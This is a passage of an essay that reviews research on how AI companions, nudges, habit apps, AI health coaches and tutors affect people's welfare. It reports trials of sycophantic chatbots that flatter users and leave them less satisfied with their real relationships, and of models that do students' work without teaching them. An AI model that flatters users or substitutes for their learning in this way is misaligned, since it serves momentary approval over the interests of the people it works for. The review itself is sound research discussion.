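People's desire for the AI did not fade. Those who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose the model. They also said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect a month later. People liked a moderately warm model more than the warmest one and became more attached to it.

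None of this measurably improved people's health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups scored the same on emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general well-being, and didn't differ significantly on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

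Over the study, 23% of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because each person's trend in wanting comes from only four weekly answers, and some trends would rise by chance. The comparison between groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the relationship-seeking versions also discussed emotional matters, there was one more case for every 11 people.

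Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, since people are also sad when a good holiday ends. The researchers last questioned the four-week group in the final session, so they can't say whether the wanting lasted. The results still show why the choice of theory matters. A hedonist would see a novelty wearing off, while someone who counts satisfied desires might see a growing success, because users want the companion more each week and the company supplies it. This is a mild version of Parfit's addictive injection, and a good reason not to judge companion apps by usage or price alone.

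### Scoring the chatbot's behaviour

Trials on people take months and usually cover one model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which turns 26 benchmarks into 809 checks on how a chatbot behaves. 460 of the checks test for behaviour that should help people, such as encouraging contact with friends, and 349 test for behaviour that might harm them, such as doing a student's work without teaching anything. One language model plays a teenager or an adult in a conversation of up to six turns with the chatbot, and another judges whether the behaviour occurred.

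The study covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in 48,540 conversations. The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the judge. The simulated users were told to press for a failure, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet these problems.

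ImpactBench draws on theories that resemble an objective list, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare. One of the theories is self-determination theory, according to which people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. Another is Tyler VanderWeele's account of flourishing, which includes health, purpose and financial stability. If those theories are right, a high score is a reason to expect good effects. But as with HumanAgencyBench, some of what ImpactBench counts as a weakness may not be bad for people, such as leading with a recommendation when someone is choosing between two jobs. Researchers still need to test whether the scores predict whose lives go better, which they could do by randomly assigning people to high-scoring or low-scoring chatbots for several months.

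### Kind lies and unwanted protection

If only welfare matters, telling a lie that improves someone's life is the right thing to do. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found a reply less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from AI. A counselling service might therefore improve its users' mood by passing its chatbot off as a person.

Defenders of the criterion can reply that welfare is more than mood. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought we have reason to refuse it, because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. Similarly, a man who wants another human being to care about him doesn't get what he wants from a disguised chatbot, however good he feels. People also tend to discover lies. Once they learn that some counsellors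 are chatbots in disguise, they may trust the real ones less, and a full count of welfare includes that loss.

These replies deal with most lies, but not all. The false statistic that sent a woman to her doctor in time may have improved her life on every theory of welfare, and she may never find out it was false. It seems better to drop the claim that only welfare matters, and use welfare to judge whether the lie harmed her but not whether it wronged her.

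The criterion also seems to allow companies to overrule people for their own good. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic case. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering chatbot and others with a neutral one. The flattered group felt better after these conversations but were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. A company that aimed only at welfare might take that chatbot away from them.

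Mill replied in *On Liberty* that people usually know their own interests better than anyone who wants to interfere. This is less convincing here, because no single user could notice that a different chatbot would have left them 0.19 points more satisfied with their friends. A better reply is that overruling people is itself bad for them, if they need autonomy as self-determination theorists believe, and that such a small gain hardly makes up for it. The company could tell users about the trial and let them choose. Kirk and Summerfield, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, likewise want AI systems to balance immediate well-being with long-term autonomy. The more autonomy counts as part of welfare, though, the less the welfare criterion can settle conflicts between welfare and autonomy.

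### Slow effects and hidden losers

Some effects take longer to appear than most trials last. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues let participants use AI again, those who had abstained for longer felt more competent and autonomous than the others. Neither difference had been significant when the abstinence ended.

Two longer studies followed people for about a year, but neither randomly assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so other differences between people could explain the results. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots had lower well-being, and the analysis linked this mainly to spending less time with others in person. However, the study measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, which makes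 it hard to tell which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

These findings are compatible with short-term relief, since a chatbot could make someone less lonely now and still leave them with fewer friends a year later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one study in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, and another in which daily texting with a human peer worked better.

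Longer trials would help, but a company may replace its product before a two-year trial ends. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by tracking things that change early and affect people later, such as how often they see their friends. If researchers establish that seeing friends less makes people lonelier, that finding will still be useful when the next model comes out.

Averages can also hide people who end up worse off, as they did with the two tutoring programs. To look for such people, Luettgau and colleagues counted those whose depression or anxiety rose past a clinical threshold, and found about 6 to 8% in every group, including the one that chatted about hobbies. The advice therefore didn't noticeably raise the total, but it could still have harmed some people and protected about as many others. Researchers could look for the individuals who are harmed by having the same people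 use a chatbot in some weeks and not in others. This would work for effects on mood or sleep, but not for advice to leave a husband, because a woman can't alternate between following it and ignoring it.

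## Nudges: defaults, prompts and personalised reminders

The most powerful kind of nudge is usually the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation was 86% among these employees and 49% among those hired shortly before the change, who had to sign up. People may stay with a default because opting out takes effort, or because they read it as advice. Many of the new employees also kept the default contribution and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

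Other nudges rely on salience, social comparison or timing. Large print makes a meal's calorie count harder to overlook. An energy company may tell a household that it uses more gas than its neighbours, which is informative and may also be embarrassing. A reminder can be timed to arrive when people can act on it.

### What AI adds

A cafeteria manager has to put the same dish at eye level for everyone, but software can tailor a nudge to each person and keep adjusting it as it collects data on how they respond. The legal scholar Karen Yeung gave this kind of nudge its name in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016). An exercise app might learn that one woman ignores reminders before work but often goes for a walk if it messages her at lunchtime. Language models can now write the messages too.

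*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages on 233 students in Beijing dormitories in winter 2024–25. A chatbot sent every student a weekly report on their electricity and hot-water use. For one group, a language model added suggestions based on each student's circumstances, recent use and earlier replies. This group used 32.4% less electricity than before the trial, compared with 14.1% less for students who received the report as text and 16.0% less for those who received it as an image. The difference for hot water was smaller and not statistically significant.

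No group received standard advice, so the trial can't separate the effect of personalising the suggestions from the effect of giving any suggestions. It goes further than research on people's intentions, such as the survey experiment in *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), because the outcome came from meters and bills, although the students sent in the readings themselves.

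*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) isolates the effect of personalisation better, because it kept an AI adviser's recommendation and evidence the same and varied whether the adviser tailored its arguments to the person's circumstances. Tailoring raised the rate at which people reconsidered their decisions from 35.0% to 59.2%, but didn't detectably change their ratings of the adviser's quality, likeability and trustworthiness. Tailored argument is closer to persuasion than to a nudge, so the result may not carry over to defaults or reminders.

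People also increasingly let AI agents choose for them, and nudges work on the agents, so a seller could change what someone buys without that person ever seeing the nudge. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested default options and other nudges on agents. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), when the user's profile described someone receptive to nudges, shopping agents followed a nudge almost every time and mostly disregarded price and ratings. With the opposite profile, the nudge had almost no effect. Both papers tested models that are now old, but sellers have an obvious reason to look for similar weaknesses in newer ones. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) presents evidence from the online marketplace Etsy that they have begun to do so.

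### How large the effects are

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.43 after a correction. At 0.43, the average person who received a nudge would do more of the encouraged behaviour than about 67% of people who didn't, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

Successful experiments are more likely to be published, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a combination of statistical models. Some of the models estimate how much more likely certain results were to be published than others. Other models check whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, and use the trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Models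 that better predict the data get more weight. The corrected average was 0.04, which would put the average nudged person ahead of only about 52% of people who weren't nudged.

| Type of nudge | Example | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | A default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Information | A label or social comparison | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | A reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 |
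| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The title of the reanalysis is a little stronger than its results. For information nudges, the evidence was about 34 to 1 against an average effect. For all nudges together it was inconclusive, and when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, it was about 3 to 1 in favour of an effect. The evidence on structure nudges was also inconclusive. Effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. The bloggers at Data Colada object to averaging such different interventions at all, and an average of pension defaults and calorie labels indeed describes neither.

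DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided publication bias more effectively by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest US nudge units, teams that test nudges for governments, whether or not the trial had succeeded. The 126 trials in their data covered 23 million people. These trials raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication.

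Newer reviews are no more encouraging. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covered 89 studies of health behaviour and found a small average effect, which also disappeared after correction. These corrections discount small studies with large effects the most, so the Beijing result needs repeating in a larger trial.

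A typical nudge is hardly worth investigating under the divergence criterion, although an average effect of 1.4 percentage points could mean that about one person in 70 does something they would not otherwise have done.

### What people would pay to receive a nudge or avoid it

When a letter from an energy company leads a household to use less gas, the household may have fixed a draught or may be sitting in a cold room feeling guilty. A change in one behaviour can also displace another, which *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines as substitution. For example, a woman whose app gets her to walk at lunchtime might skip her evening swim.

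Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, measured how much home energy reports were worth to the people who received them. These letters compare a household's energy use with that of similar homes nearby and give advice on saving energy. After sending them to nearly 10,000 households in New York State for a winter, they asked recipients to make a series of choices between a cheque plus another year of reports and a cheque alone. Someone who prefers four more reports plus $9 to $10 alone values the reports at $1 or more, while someone who prefers $9 alone to the reports plus $10 would pay at least $1 to avoid them.

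According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, households valued a second year of energy reports at about $2.80 on average, but 34% preferred not to receive them even for free. Reminding people that the reports compared them with their neighbours lowered the average valuation by $0.69. Heavy energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel pressured or guilty.

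Saving energy also cost households about $2.10 each in money, time, comfort and peace of mind. After counting these costs, the researchers estimated a gain to society of $0.77 per household. Leaving out the costs would raise the estimate to about $2.87, nearly four times as much.

The price people put on the reports is better evidence than a star rating of whether they endorse them on reflection, because they had received the reports for a winter and had real money at stake. It is still imperfect evidence, since people can only put a price on effects they have noticed. Using less gas also benefits other people by reducing pollution. That may justify sending reports to households that would rather not have them, but the company shouldn't then describe the reports as help for those households.

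### Moving the wrong people

A nudge can make people worse off even if it moves the average choice in the right direction. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, illustrate this with two kinds of sugary-drink customer. "Inattentives" drink too many because they don't think about their health, while "health nuts" already drink the right amount for them.

Suppose 100 inattentive people each buy a drink they would be better off without. Their losses are spread evenly between nothing and £1, so they average 50p and total £50. The shop could try either of two warning labels. The inattentive customers ignore label A, but it scares 100 health-conscious customers out of each buying a drink worth, on average, 50p more to them than it cost. Label B stops the 100 inattentive customers from buying the drink and affects nobody else.

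| | Drinks sold | Loss to inattentive customers | Loss to health-conscious customers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 100 too many | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| Label A | The right number | £50 | £50 | £100 |
| Label B | The right number | £0 | £0 | £0 |

A study of sales would find that both labels worked equally well, although label A doubled the loss and label B eliminated it. In the simplest version of the model, with no taxes or market power, the total loss is proportional to:

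(average distortion)² + variance of distortions

A distortion is the amount by which someone overvalues or undervalues the drink. With no label, the distortion is £1 for the inattentive group and zero for the others. With groups of equal size, the average is therefore 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.5. With label A, the distortions are £1 and −£1, so the average falls to zero but the variance rises to 1.

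Allcott and colleagues looked for this pattern in two experiments. In one, 2,619 people chose between sugary and sugar-free drinks, and about a fifth received a pack they had chosen. Warning and nutrition labels lowered what people would pay for a 12-pack of sugary drinks by $0.43 on average. The graphic warning had the largest average effect, but it was almost three times smaller among people who said they "definitely" drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

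In the other experiment, 1,267 car owners made hypothetical choices between cars to lease. Fuel economy labels reduced what they would pay for the less efficient car by $59 a year. If everyone had responded equally, society would have gained an estimated $4.36 per car each year. But people's responses varied widely and had little relation to their mistakes, so the estimate was a loss of $0.07 per car each year.

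These figures depend on strong assumptions, particularly about who was drinking too much. They are stronger evidence that average effects can mislead than that labels are harmful. The drink labels produced a small estimated gain overall when there was no tax on sugary drinks.

### Defaults that people know about

A company can set a default without lying or putting pressure on anyone, so the accounts of manipulation differ on whether doing so is manipulative. Susser and colleagues would object to a company that secretly exploits people's inertia. On Noggle's account there may be nothing wrong, because someone who leaves a box ticked need not have a false belief or be acting against their better judgment. Klenk would object if the company chose the default because it worked, without caring whether people had a reason to accept it.

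Experiments suggest that defaults still influence people who know about them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people a hypothetical form about their care at the end of life, with a default that favoured either comfort or prolonging life. The default influenced even people the researchers had told about it beforehand. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that explaining a default contribution to climate protection didn't significantly weaken its effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, concludes that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed.

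The stakes in both experiments were hypothetical or small. Even so, companies have little excuse for hiding a default, since the results suggest they lose little by disclosing it. The results are less reassuring for users, because a notice may not protect someone who would rather choose without the default's influence.

### Whether personal targeting helps

Personalisation could make nudges less likely to change the wrong people's behaviour, since software might show a warning only to customers who need it. Allcott and Kessler designed an algorithm that sends energy reports to the households where the reports would do the most good, and estimated that this targeting would double the welfare gains.

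A company can easily see who responds to a nudge, but not who was making a mistake. Software that learned from sales where to show label A would pick the health-conscious customers, because they are the ones who respond. Allcott and Kessler's algorithm could avoid this error because they had first found out how much people valued the reports. In the Beijing trial, Li and colleagues predicted larger effects for students who already cared more about the environment and had more money to live on. Personal data don't guarantee better targeting. Labels based on each driver's own mileage and petrol price didn't have a significantly larger effect on high-mileage drivers, who had the most to save.

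Targeting also makes nudges harder to scrutinise. Anyone in a cafeteria can see which dishes are at eye level and complain about it. If an app gives its users different defaults, none of them can tell what the others saw, and a general notice that the app personalises its settings doesn't explain why a user got a particular default.

Reminders are safer when they target a goal the person has already stated than when they target whatever gets a response. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) compares acceptable and manipulative messages from chatbots that support patients. One acceptable message is "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" The manipulative version orders the patient to walk 10,000 steps a day. Another manipulative message invents a statistic about how rarely similar patients skip their exercises. The paper treats the manipulative messages as banned under the EU's AI Act,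 but this seems wrong for its mildest example, an unexplained instruction to exercise, because the ban requires significant harm.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI systems should ask people questions that help them think, instead of steering them through how choices are presented. This would suit someone choosing a pension better than someone who wants a daily reminder to take a tablet, since the second person has already decided what to do. The system would still steer people to some extent, because it would choose which questions to ask.

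## Habit apps and AI health coaches

A woman who downloads a running app has usually asked for the change it brings about, whereas many people who receive a nudge have not. If the app turns her into a runner, her behaviour differs greatly from what was expected, but she chose that change. Her progress towards her own goal is therefore a better measure of whether the app helped her than the size of the change. However, she may not have agreed to every method the app uses to get her running, and after a few months she may no longer want to run more.

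### How the products build a habit

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same setting until the setting prompts it without much thought. An app can supply a cue, such as a reminder at seven each morning, and a reward, such as a badge or a streak (a count of consecutive days). Some apps add a commitment, such as a deposit the user loses by missing a week.

*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of healthy habits. The median time to form a habit was 59 days in one study and 66 in another, compared with the 21 days that popular advice suggests. Individuals took anywhere from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit. Habits that people chose themselves were generally stronger.

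A fully formed habit can be compatible with autonomy even though it runs without a fresh decision each time. Someone who uses an app to become a runner exercised her judgment when she chose that goal, and she can act on her choice more easily if she doesn't have to argue with herself every morning. She has more reason to complain if the habit she acquires is checking the app.

AI lets habit apps time their messages, hold conversations and adjust goals to the user. Sweetch, an app for people at risk of diabetes, uses a phone's location, motion sensor and calendar to decide when to send a message. A reinforcement learning algorithm adapts the messages to how the user responds. Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, uses earlier conversations and the user's mood to suggest activities such as doing a breathing exercise or complimenting someone.

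### An AI coach against human coaches

Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, compared Sweetch with human coaching. They recruited 368 overweight or obese adults with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. They randomly assigned half to receive the app and a digital scale, and referred the other half to year-long group programmes that coaches led remotely. People met the trial's benchmark if they did any of the following:

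- lost at least 5% of their weight
- lost at least 4% and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week
- lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by at least 0.2 percentage points

After a year, 31.7% of the group using the Sweetch app and 31.9% of the human-coached group had met the trial's target. People were more likely to start the app than a coached programme (93.4% against 82.7%) and more likely to complete it (63.9% against 50.3%). Researchers at Johns Hopkins ran the trial, and the US National Institutes of Health funded it. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), Sweetch's maker and the coached programmes were paid for their services but did not analyse the data.

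This is good evidence that the app did about as well as the coaches, but weaker evidence that the app helped, because the trial had no group without a programme and some people would probably have met the benchmark anyway. That comparison matters because fewer than 1% of eligible adults join a diabetes prevention programme, so the usual alternative to the app is no programme. The trial is the only randomised one among the 11 studies in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review from October 2026.

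The app's AI may not have been what helped its users. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, asked 128 of them which features had helped them reach their goals. Half credited the digital scale and 29% credited the personalised notifications, while a larger share disagreed that the notifications had helped. People may not notice what influences them, so a trial that switched off the personalisation for some users would give stronger evidence.

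Participants did equally well with the app and with human coaches, but EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports that they rated human coaching higher on every aspect of acceptability. In the app group, 46.5% said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app. The app didn't try to simulate conversation, so a chatbot might do better. People who would have preferred a human coach may still endorse the change in their health, such as losing weight.

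### The Flourish trial

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* tested Flourish, a conversational coaching app. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College to use Flourish at least two days a week or to join a waiting list. After six weeks, the app group's positive mood was about a third of a standard deviation higher than the waiting-list group's. Belonging and resilience also improved relative to the waiting-list group, but depression, anxiety, stress and negative mood did not change significantly.

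The six main positive results all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight outcomes. The students on the waiting list also had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something that was supposed to help.

The company's involvement is another reason for caution. Two authors work for Flourish's maker and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. He also presented the research on manipulative farewells, which was favourable to Flourish. The other three authors, who led recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so outsiders can check the analysis.

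The paper reports that students used the app 3.49 days a week on average, but its fortnightly counts add up to about 16 days in six weeks, or 2.6 days a week. Only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout.

### Dropout and what lasts

Outside trials, most people who install such apps soon stop opening them. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (2019), 69% of the median app's first-day users returned the next day, 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30. Fewer people drop out of trials, though a meta-analysis cited in *Attrition in Digital Self-Management Interventions* (2026) found 43% dropout across 17 studies of apps for chronic disease. Chatbots may hold people's interest better. According to *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, about 14% of participants left short trials of smartphone chatbots, compared with 24% for smartphone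 mental health programmes in general.

If an app has built a habit, the behaviour should continue without it. *Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) combined trials of digital exercise programmes that followed people after the programme ended. The effect on activity was 0.14 standard deviations at the end of the programme and 0.13 at the longest follow-up, when it was no longer statistically significant. The benefit was small but didn't clearly fade. Some participants may have kept access to the apps, which would make the effects look more durable than they are.

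The evidence is weaker for larger claims about the danger of stopping use of an app. In *Functions of Smartphone Apps and Wearable Devices Promoting Physical Activity*, a six-month study in Japan, people who gave up their fitness apps became much less active. But they weren't assigned to stop, and some may have given up the apps because they had already lost interest in exercise.

Apps can have lasting effects. HealthDay (2026) reports a trial in which 6,205 US students with mental health problems, or at high risk of them, received either a guided therapy app or a referral to college services. Two years later, the odds of having a mental disorder were 18% lower in the app group. The programme taught skills from cognitive behavioural therapy, which people can still use after deleting the app.

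### When the streak becomes the goal

Streaks can help people do what they set out to do. Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2025), in *Streaks to Success?*, randomly assigned 60,000 primary school pupils in Peru to receive different messages about an online maths platform, or none. Messages that highlighted streaks increased use of the platform. In a sample of 1,500 pupils, these messages also raised maths scores compared with no messages, but not significantly more than ordinary reminders did.

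But people can also come to value a streak for its own sake. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of how people respond when an app shows that their streak is intact or broken. In one, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, everyone completed four strength exercises, but the researchers told some people that the app had failed to log the last one. Given a choice of next exercise, 66% of those with an intact streak stayed with strength training, compared with 58% of those with a broken one. Both groups had done the same exercises, so only the record could explain the difference. Almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advert, to keep or repair a streak.

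In May 2016, GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed its streak counters without warning, which allowed a test of their effect outside the laboratory. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change. Among streaks of at least two weeks, the share that passed 100 days fell from 4.4% in early 2016 to 2.0% in early 2017. During streaks of 60 days or more, developers made only one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% afterwards, apparently because some had been doing the minimum to keep the count going. Weekend work also fell slightly.

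A language learner might spend two minutes on an easy lesson just before midnight to save a 200-day streak. Doing this once does her no harm, and it may keep her going until she has time for a proper lesson. It becomes a problem if she keeps choosing easy lessons because they are the quickest way to protect the streak, or gives up Spanish when the streak ends.

Companies have a reason to tolerate this. In an interview with the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), Barasch calls streaks a "win-win" because they help people reach their goals and the extra engagement makes the business money. But engagement and progress toward a goal can diverge. Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) lists daily active users first among its results, at 52.7 million. By that measure, the learner's two-minute lesson counts as much as an hour of study, and someone who stops because they have learned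 enough Spanish counts as a loss.

### Tracking and disordered eating

Calorie and fitness trackers may harm people by giving them what they asked for. Eikey interviewed 24 women for *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (2021). They described becoming fixated on numbers and said the apps triggered or worsened their symptoms. Warnings don't reliably help, because some people treat a message that they have eaten too little as encouragement, according to *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025).

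In the 27 studies that Moody and colleagues reviewed, surveys fairly consistently linked trackers with disordered eating, but experiments did not reproduce the link. People who already restrict their food may simply be more likely to download a tracker. *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (2021) reports a randomised trial in which the app had no effect on mental health or health behaviours.

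That trial's results are reassuring for the women who took part, but it excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder or who scored as high-risk on a questionnaire, as *Social media use and weight bias internalization* explains. This was a sensible precaution, but it means we can't draw conclusions from the trial about the women in most danger. Prior consent is poor protection for them. A woman with anorexia may sincerely ask an AI coach to hold her to 900 calories a day, and a coach that does so serves her stated goal while damaging her health. The welfare criterion gives a clear reason to refuse, whatever she has agreed to.

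### Who set the lock

Some people install an app to curb their own phone use. One sec delays the opening of apps that the user has selected, then offers a chance to back out. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), David Grüning, Frederik Riedel (who developed one sec) and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. The users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open a selected app, and by the sixth week they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first. They had chosen to use one sec, so the results may not apply to people who did not choose the delay.

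One sec leaves each decision to the user, while a stricter commitment device penalises users who change their minds. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested one in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). They offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted, but the offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by about 3 percentage points, and a surprise test at one year found a similar effect.

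People can also choose such devices badly. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John studied savers in the Philippines who picked their own savings plan and their own penalty for abandoning it. More than half of them defaulted, and many paid for a commitment that didn't work. They had consented to the penalty but misjudged how they would behave under it.

Suppose a woman sets her phone to block videos after eleven at night and tells an AI coach to refuse if she later asks to remove the block. At half past eleven, she asks. If the coach refuses, she misses only one evening of videos. The coach could reasonably keep the block until morning and remove it then if she still wants it gone. This gives her earlier decision some weight without making it permanent.

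The case for holding a user to a commitment is much weaker if something has happened that she didn't foresee. A runner who says her knee hurts should be able to cancel her training plan immediately, without having to prove it. She may be making an excuse, but a missed run is less serious than the injury she could suffer if the coach wrongly doubted her. If she only told the coach that she wanted to run three times a week, she set a goal without asking to be held to it, so the coach can remind her of the goal but has no permission to penalise her.

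A company can set a lock too, for instance by making subscribers phone an office to cancel. Like the block on videos, this makes it harder to act on a change of mind. But the subscriber didn't ask for the obstacle, and the company profits when she gives up. A streak counter that the company turns on by default is a milder obstacle of the same kind, because the user loses her streak if she stops and the company decides what counts as a missed day. If she could turn the counter on herself, hide it when she liked and choose her rest days, it would be much closer to the lock she set on her phone.

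Lock-in isn't objectionable just because the company profits from it. Someone might buy a year's gym membership because the expense will make her go. It matters more whether she knew what she would lose by leaving and wanted that as a motive.

### Testing a habit app

How easily users can leave is the simplest thing to check. Researchers could ask people to cancel, turn off reminders and export their records, and time how long it takes. If a user has set a lock, researchers could check that it opens on request after the delay she agreed to, and immediately in an emergency.

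They could then check how the coach responds when users revise their goals. If a man changes his target from five runs a week to two, a good coach would plan for two. A coach that keeps presenting five as his real goal, or resets his streak because he lowered the target, is still working towards a goal he has dropped.

The most informative test would measure results on the user's own goal. Suppose a company randomly hides the streak counter in its running app from half of new users, and six months later those with the counter open the app on 25 days a month and the others on 18. If both groups run twice a week, the counter has increased app use but not running. The follow-up has to include people who deleted the app, because usage figures look the same for someone who now runs without it and someone who gave up running in the second week.

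## Tutoring: performance with the tool and skill without it

A girl starting algebra can't know what it will be like to understand it, whereas a woman who downloads a running app already has a fair idea of what running is like. The girl's opinion beforehand is therefore a poor guide to whether a maths tutor will be good for her. A tutor also aims to change what she can do for the rest of her life, so the most effective tutors will do worst on any criterion that counts large, lasting changes against them, as they did on divergence.

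Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is the ability that remains afterwards. An AI system can improve performance without improving learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records are much better evidence of people using skills they already have than of people gaining new ones.

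### How help builds skill or replaces it

Suppose a pupil is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. A tutor might ask what she could subtract from both sides, let her try, and tell her if she gets it wrong. She then has to recall a rule, apply it and find out whether she applied it correctly. If a chatbot just replies "x = 5", she gets the same homework mark without doing any of this.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe both effects in a model of a student writing an essay. Her knowledge, K, depends on her effort in reading, r, and in writing, w:

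K = ar + bw

Here a and b are how much she learns from each unit of effort. She works partly to learn the subject and partly to get a good mark, and each extra unit of effort is harder for her than the last. An AI tutor raises a, because she can ask about whatever she doesn't understand. If AI writes the essay, her own work no longer improves her mark, so she reads and writes less. With every constant in the model set to 1, she gains 5 units of knowledge without AI. A tutor that raises a to 1.5 increases this to 7.5, but if she also lets it write the essay, she gains only 3.25.

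### The trial in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this difference with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Their study, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised and took an exam on similar problems without help.

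The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. The rest had a version of it that was supplied with correct solutions and common mistakes from their teachers, and instructed to give hints but never the full answer. For each chatbot group, the table shows the average score of pupils without a chatbot plus the estimated effect of that group's chatbot.

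| | Practice, with any help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
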